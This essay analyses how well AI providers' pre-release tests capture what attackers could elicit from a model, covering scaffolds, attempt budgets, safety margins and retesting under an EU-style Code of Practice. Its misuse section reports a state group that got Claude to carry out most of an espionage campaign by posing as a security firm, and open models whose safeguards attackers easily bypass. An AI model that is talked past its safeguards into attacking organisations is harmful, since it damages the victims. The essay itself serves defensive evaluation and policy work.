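When testers try to cause harm with a model and fail, the provider may infer that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this inference is sound only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding and exploiting dangerous uses. Testers who overlook one good method can give false assurance, even if they beat the attackers at everything else. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet this condition in principle but very probably didn't in 2024.

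The first testers of a model can get far less out of it than later testers do. On CyberSecEval 2, a cyber security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have greatly underestimated what attackers could do with the model.

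Providers can use a helpful-only model, fine-tune it for the dangerous task and inspect its reasoning, while an attacker usually has to trick the released version. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could put testers ahead, as long as attackers can't get the weights. Once a provider publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model themselves. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. A provider whose security would stop a criminal gang but not a state can therefore count on this advantage only in scenarios where the attacker is the gang.

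Attackers outnumber testers and have more time. Their numbers matter because finding a better setup is partly luck. Suppose each of 500 groups independently has a 1% chance of finding a scaffold that doubles a model's success rate. The chance that at least one group finds it is 99%, compared with 18% for a test team that makes 20 equally promising tries. The groups' advantage shrinks if most of them use the same public framework, because they then repeat one another's search. If the successful group publishes its scaffold before the test, the testers can use it too. The provider is most at risk from discoveries that attackers keep private or make after the test.

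Barnett and Thiergart also argued that if a model is no better than a human expert, a skilled attacker such as a state may find it easier to use its own experts than to spend months on elicitation. They warned that this would change if AI made attacks much cheaper or let attackers automate them at scale. Cost is now a much weaker deterrent, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168.

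They also predicted that future models might depend less on scaffolds and special tools, though they called this very uncertain. This has largely happened for self-contained coding tasks, where competent scaffolds now get similar scores. On such tasks, an attacker has less to gain from a clever harness that the testers didn't think of.

The condition matters only when a provider wants to conclude that a model is safe. A provider with good security could plausibly outdo amateurs and small criminal groups if it uses the best public attack tools and allows enough attempts. The provider would find it much harder to show that it had outdone a state.

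### What $10,000 buys

Even with the same setup as a tester, an attacker can concentrate its budget on one target. Suppose Larkfield tests L4 on 71 hacking tasks with five runs each. At AISI's March 2026 average of about $10 per run, the 355 runs cost about $3,550. A misuser with $10,000 has less than three times as much money but can make about 1,000 attempts at one target.

Suppose one of the 71 tasks closely resembles that target, and L4 succeeds at it in 0.3% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is then

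- 1 − 0.997⁵ ≈ 1.5% for Larkfield's five runs on the task
- 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95% for the misuser's 1,000 attempts.

Larkfield would almost certainly see no successes on a task that the misuser would almost certainly complete. To match the misuser's chance of seeing a success, Larkfield would have to spend $10,000 on that task, or $710,000 for all 71 tasks. It could instead choose the five most worrying tasks and run each 1,000 times for $50,000, which a large provider can easily afford.

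The example may overstate the risk to Larkfield, because a real company might notice the first few hundred attempts and close the gap. But many criminals don't care which company they break into. With the same $10,000, the misuser could attack 1,000 companies once each, so no company would see repeated attempts. If the average success rate were 0.3%, about three attacks would succeed.

A project by defenders suggests that sums of this size are enough to find serious flaws in real systems. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that £13,000 in tokens paid for a month of searching for weaknesses across nine government organisations. The models found critical flaws, including one that let an outsider set off an automated process by posting a specially written comment on a proposed code change. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited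 them. Finding a flaw is easier than carrying out a whole attack, especially for people examining their own systems. Even so, it is hard to argue that a misuser couldn't afford a serious search at this price.

### Could the Code's outside attacker serve as a yardstick?

The Code quantifies the resources of one kind of attacker, but only in its rules on protecting the model, above all against theft of its weights. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory's security goal has to cover "non-state external threats". The glossary by Samwald and colleagues describes these as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cyber security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They start with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target organisation.

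Appendix 3.2 doesn't mention this group of ten professionals, so testing for a weaker group doesn't by itself breach the elicitation rules. The group would still be a sensible default for cyber scenarios, because a provider that assumed a much weaker one would have to explain why ten professionals might steal its model but wouldn't use it to attack anyone else.

The comparison would also show how much a short test leaves out. If "several months" means four, ten attackers have about 800 working days between them. A test team would need 40 people to do as much work in the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. That overstates the gap, since the attackers would spend much of their time on the operation rather than on improving the setup. If they spent a tenth of their budget running a model at AISI's price, they could make roughly 10,000 attempts.

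The definition is a poor standard for other risks. Ten hackers won't necessarily have laboratory skills, and the Code's description of biological and chemical risks includes lowering the barriers for newcomers as well as helping experts do more damage. The definition also excludes states, so a provider shouldn't treat these hackers as the strongest attackers it has to consider.

### What real misusers have used

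Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected and stopped. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers persuaded Claude that they were a security firm testing defences, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation independently. *GTG-1002*, a page named after Anthropic's label for the group, adds that the attackers ran several copies of Claude Code to coordinate and carry out the work.

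A year later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", harnesses written by security professionals to test defences and now used by attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The NCSC named six frameworks. Artex was attracting the most attention, and an attacker reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October. According to the NCSC, the frameworks search faster and more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, learn from failures at once and cost little to run. But the attackers exploited only known types of weakness.

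Some of these attackers need very little skill. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike said that the safeguards of older open models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome, and that attackers who fail can start a new session.

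The table compares these setups with AISI's hardest test.

| | Zero Energy test | 2025 espionage campaign | Attacks since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude | Cheap open models or illegally resold access |
| Software | AISI's setup, plus tools the models built | Several copies of Claude Code | Attack frameworks such as Artex |
| Safeguards | Switched off | On, but the attackers tricked the model | Easy to overcome in older open models |
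| Human help | None reported | The remaining 10–20% of the work | Very basic instructions in one case |
| Target | A simulated network with no planted route | About 30 real organisations | Organisations with known types of weakness |

The espionage group's setup was weaker than a good test because the group had to deceive a model with its safeguards on, and Anthropic could detect and stop the attack. It was stronger because people could step in. An agent working alone may fail at a difficult step that a skilled operator could help it past in a few minutes. A provider could measure the effect of such help by letting a security professional give limited assistance when an agent gets stuck, and recording how much it needed.

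The attackers of autumn 2026 appear to have used weaker models than the leading developers' newest ones, and they went after easier targets than Zero Energy. But their harnesses were more specialised than the command line and standard software used in many tests. If Larkfield tested L4 with only a command line, it would learn little about what L4 could do inside Artex. In Booz Allen's experiment, a harness raised a low-ranked model to the level of the leader, which suggests that running L4 inside Artex could matter a lot.

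In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. The autumn attacks fit that forecast. Open models are also not far behind the leading models. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that compared the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 with leading US models released one to two months earlier. Kimi did about as well on structured cyber tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

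These cases are the minimum a cyber test should match, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC says current frameworks are easy to detect but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Other analysts told Johnson that attackers increasingly build custom software for each operation. A test that matches only the public frameworks may therefore cover a shrinking share of what attackers use.

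### Where the duty plausibly ends

For a cyber scenario about a criminal group, Larkfield should at least test a helpful-only version of L4 in its own coding agent and in the leading public attack frameworks. It should allow as many tokens and attempts as the group could afford, or use smaller tests to estimate how L4 would perform with that budget. It should also use the public frameworks in a scenario about a novice, since the Argentine case shows that an agent may need little instruction.

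Larkfield plausibly doesn't have to test with setups that it couldn't discover or reproduce with a serious effort, such as a company's private harness or a spy agency's secret methods. It also needn't give a lone novice the resources of a professional team. But it still has to allow for what it left out, because Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a safety margin that reflects possible under-elicitation and, for example, the past accuracy of similar assessments. If outsiders had regularly doubled the scores of Larkfield's earlier models, a thin margin for L4 would be hard to justify.

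The Code leaves several cases undecided:

- **State attackers.** The Code doesn't specify whether a provider's cyber scenarios must include a state. After the 2025 campaign, a provider would struggle to call its scenarios "appropriate" if none did, but it could argue that matching a state's elicitation is impossible.
- **Frameworks that people run with weaker models.** Read literally, the second minimum might not cover Artex if people ran it only on cheap open models. The first minimum probably does, because L4's misusers could get the framework too.
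- **Large numbers of attempts.** The Code lists test-time compute among the means of elicitation, which suggests that an attacker's 1,000 attempts are part of what a provider must match. It is unclear whether the provider has to make all 1,000 or may extrapolate from fewer.
- **Human help during an attack.** The Code defines elicitation as technical work, which may not include an expert who gets an agent past a difficult step. Human uplift studies, which the Code lists among possible evaluation methods, would capture this kind of help.
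- **Many attackers at once.** "Misuse actors" could mean each group separately or all of them together. A test team might be better than any one of 500 groups and still miss the scaffold that one of them finds.

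## What should happen when setups improve after the test?

A provider should treat a finding that its model is safe enough as valid for a limited period. It should retest the model when that period ends, or sooner if someone finds a much better setup. A test that was sound at release can become misleading because the scaffolds, tools and prices around a model may change even if the model doesn't. For example, after Claude Opus 5 was released, outside developers got a far higher ARC-AGI-3 score from it by using their own harness. AISI also points out that falling token prices make larger budgets affordable, so a capability that is too expensive to use today may become cheap.

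### What the Code requires

The Code by Samwald and colleagues requires providers to allow for such changes in advance. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines tiers of risk, based at least on what a model can do, and applies a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take into account:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
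- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or a poor record in similar assessments
- the chance that safeguards will fail or that people will get around them.

The Code gives no figure for the margin. Larkfield has to allow separately for today's score being too low and for the score rising later, because a single allowance for both may be too small. Measure 4.2 also requires a signatory to take measures before it proceeds if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will "soon" become unacceptable, but the Code doesn't define "soon".

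Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report must describe the margin and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. A condition such as "if capabilities change materially" would be of little use, because nobody could tell when it had come true. Larkfield could instead name events that it can check:

- A public harness raises L4's success rate on a fixed set of hacking tasks by more than 10 percentage points.
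- The price of running L4 falls by half.
- Someone gets L4 to complete an attack range on which it failed every time in Larkfield's tests.

Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its justification. One such ground is that a condition the provider named in advance has been met. Others are access to additional tools, an increase in inference compute, a material change in how people build the model into AI systems, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. A fall in token prices isn't on the Code's list, but Larkfield can make it a trigger by naming it as a condition.

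The update requires a new full risk assessment, including elicitation under Appendix 3.2. If Larkfield gives L4 a new tool and this triggers an update, Larkfield must finish the assessment before it releases the change. If an outsider publishes a better harness, Larkfield should finish within a "reasonable" time after it learns of the grounds for an update. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor their models after release, which makes such a harness harder to miss. Suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums.

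Each provider must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip this routine update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The provider will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the provider has identified.

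A much better public harness arguably changes what L4's surroundings allow it to do, because the Code lists access to tools and computing power under affordances and other sources of risk. That would weaken Larkfield's case if it claimed the exception for unchanged models because L4's weights are the same. The exception for an upcoming model leaves a gap if the older one stays on sale, because testing the new model doesn't fully cover the old one. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. Under either exception, Larkfield would still have to update the report if it had grounds to doubt its original justification.

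### How large have later gains been?

The best-known attempt to compare such gains is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with a new technique as an unaided model trained with compute C′, then

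compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. The one-time cost of the extra training was typically less than 1% of the cost of training the original model, but some techniques made the model much more expensive to run.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | More than 20 | About 0.1% of original training | Unchanged |
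| Prompting it to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers, which may have favoured benchmarks on which a technique did well. A high figure can also mean that extra training compute barely helps on that benchmark. Gains from several techniques probably don't multiply. The measure also doesn't work for many agent scaffolds, because no amount of training would let a model without tools browse the web. Larkfield can't use it to work out how many percentage points to add to L4's score. But the study does show why a small fixed buffer is risky. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer,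 and if that is measured in training compute, several of these techniques would each have used it up.

A more recent paper on agents, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much an attacker could improve an open model with only eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. The attacker had no outside help and could use the time in five ways: making more attempts, allowing longer runs, rewriting the prompt after failures, training the model on its own successes, or having the model redesign its scaffold. Performance on a set of hacking puzzles for high school students rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. The eight hours would cost $24 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The model was small even for 2025 and the test set had only 36 puzzles, so the percentage may not apply to a leading model. The result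 is still good evidence that a lack of money won't stop people from improving a model whose weights they can download.

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that by early 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and state-of-the-art agents 87%. They warned that the forecast might be too conservative because it left out recent advances in the use of inference compute. It does seem to have been too low for simple setups. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, solved 75.2% in Lin and colleagues' scaffold with only a command line, and their improved scaffold added just 0.4 percentage points. A provider that had used the forecast to set its margin would have underestimated how well the model would do with a simple scaffold and overestimated how much a better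 one would add.

A larger token budget can matter more than either, as AISI's time-horizon estimates for cyber tasks showed. This gain requires no new inventions, so a provider can measure much of it before release.

### Can cheap runs predict expensive ones?

If tests with a small budget could predict how a model would perform with a much larger one, a provider could include the gain in its risk assessment without doing all the larger runs. AISI still considers it an open question whether they can. The most developed methods predict the effect of making many separate attempts.

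Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared forecasts from small samples with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. A common method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier alternative consistently underestimated success rates for large numbers of attempts, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

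Their own method estimates how success rates vary from task to task. It assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average success rate is α/(α + β), and the forecast is

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ],

where E means the average over that distribution of success rates p. Two sets of tasks with the same average can have very different futures. With α = 1 and β = 19, the average is 5% and the forecast for 100 attempts is 84%. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.9, the average is also 5%, but the forecast is only 34%, because far more of the tasks have a success rate close to zero. Testers therefore learn most from the hardest tasks, and Kazdan and colleagues give those tasks the most attempts.

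Their forecasts were closer to the real results than those of the other methods. However, the forecasts assume that attempts are independent, which excludes an attacker who learns from failures. The researchers also couldn't check success rates below about one in 10,000, and developers may need forecasts for many more than 10,000 attempts.

The effect of making a single run longer is harder to predict. *When Agents Slow Down* tracked agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. Their solutions kept improving, but the gain from each doubling of tokens rose to a peak and then declined. Extending a straight line from earlier results could therefore underestimate later performance if those results came from before the peak, and would overestimate it if they came from the peak itself. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), accuracy eventually levelled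 off or fell as runs got longer, partly because agents abandoned correct answers. But the researchers forced those agents to keep working until they had used the whole budget, whereas an attacker can stop after breaking into a server.

A forecast can also fail because people switch to a different setup. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, picking the best of several answers solved 80% of the tasks, while an agent loop that used feedback solved only 58%. With 5,000 tokens, picking the best answer still solved about 78%, but the loop solved 93%. Someone who chose the better setup at 1,000 tokens and forecast only its results would have missed the loop's improvement.

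A curve for one kind of task also may not apply to another. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised success on a set of hacking challenges but didn't reliably help on a test of defensive security work. Larkfield could check its method by fitting a curve to L4's results at up to 25 million tokens, predicting the result at 50 million, and then running that test. The prediction error would help it set the margin, although the error could be much larger at a billion tokens.

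### When would a model cross the threshold?

Suppose Larkfield's threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of long hacking tasks. L4 scores 20% with 50 million tokens per attempt, which costs $10, and gains 5 percentage points each time the budget doubles. The number of doublings needed is

d = (threshold − current score) / gain per doubling = (50 − 20) / 5 = 6.

The table follows a misuser who can pay up to $40 per attempt, assuming that the price of running L4 halves every six months.

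| Doublings | Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost today | When the misuser can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million | 20% | $10 | Now |
| 1 | 100 million | 25% | $20 | Now |
| 2 | 200 million | 30% | $40 | Now |
| 3 | 400 million | 35% | $80 | 6 months |
| 4 | 800 million | 40% | $160 | 12 months |
| 5 | 1.6 billion | 45% | $320 | 18 months |
| 6 | 3.2 billion | 50% | $640 | 24 months |

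L4 reaches the threshold for this misuser after two years, with no change to the model or the scaffold. If prices halved only once a year, it would take four years. If someone published a scaffold that added 10 points at every budget, L4 would need only four doublings and would reach the threshold after one year instead of two.

Small errors in the curve can shift the date a lot. With a gain of 4 points per doubling, L4 would cross after 33 months. With a gain of 6 points, it would cross after 18. If the curve levelled off at 40%, L4 would never cross. The assumed price trend matters just as much. Ruiloba Portilla's 73-fold yearly fall in costs is probably too fast for L4, because much of that fall may come from newer models, while L4 stays the same.

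Prices affect only misusers with little money. Anyone willing to pay $640 per attempt could reach 50% today, including a group with the €1 million budget in the Code's definition of an outside attacker. If a scenario involves such a group, Larkfield should already treat L4 as having crossed the threshold.

### How large should the margin be?

If scores keep rising with larger budgets and prices keep falling, a margin that covered all future improvements would make almost every capable model fail. Larkfield could not release L4 even for uses that would stay safe for years, and the test would no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

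A provider can avoid this by sizing the margin for a stated period and committing to retest the model when the period ends. Suppose Larkfield expects better scaffolds to add 5 points every six months and thinks today's score could be 8 points too low. For the misuser with $40 per attempt, the calculation would be:

| | Retest after 6 months | Retest after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| L4's score today | 30% | 30% |
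| Allowance for cheaper tokens | 5 points | 10 points |
| Allowance for better scaffolds | 5 points | 10 points |
| Allowance for error in today's score | 8 points | 8 points |
| Score with margin | 48% | 58% |

L4 stays just below the 50% threshold if Larkfield retests it after six months, but not if it waits a year. The allowances here are invented, but Larkfield could base real ones on how much outsiders had improved its earlier models' scores. A developer can also build in a margin by making a test easier to pass. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a task as passed if the model succeeded as little as 10% of the time.

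The six-month calculation is sound only if the retest takes place. If Larkfield skipped it because L4's weights hadn't changed, it would be relying on a margin that had run out. Larkfield also has to be able to act on a bad result, for example by restricting access or withdrawing the model, which it can do because customers reach L4 through its servers. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use its model and can stop risky enhancements. A provider that publishes its model's weights can't restrict or withdraw the model later, so its margin has to last for as long as people are likely to use the model. Under the assumptions above, L4 would not pass if Larkfield published its weights.

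Frequent retests take time and computing power, and testers are already short of both, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Larkfield could use less of each by running each promising new harness on a small, fixed set of tasks and starting an early full retest only if the score jumps. Measure 1.2 allows such lighter checks between full assessments. A small set would reveal a large improvement but could easily miss one of 5 points, so Larkfield would still need the scheduled retest.

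No provider appears to have publicly raised its risk rating for a released model because elicitation improved. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra concerned an unreleased model, and Anthropic thought the gaps it found in its own tests in 2024 had probably made little difference. A provider may have changed its judgement in a confidential report to the AI Office. The clearest public change has come from an outside tester, AISI, which now evaluates leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.
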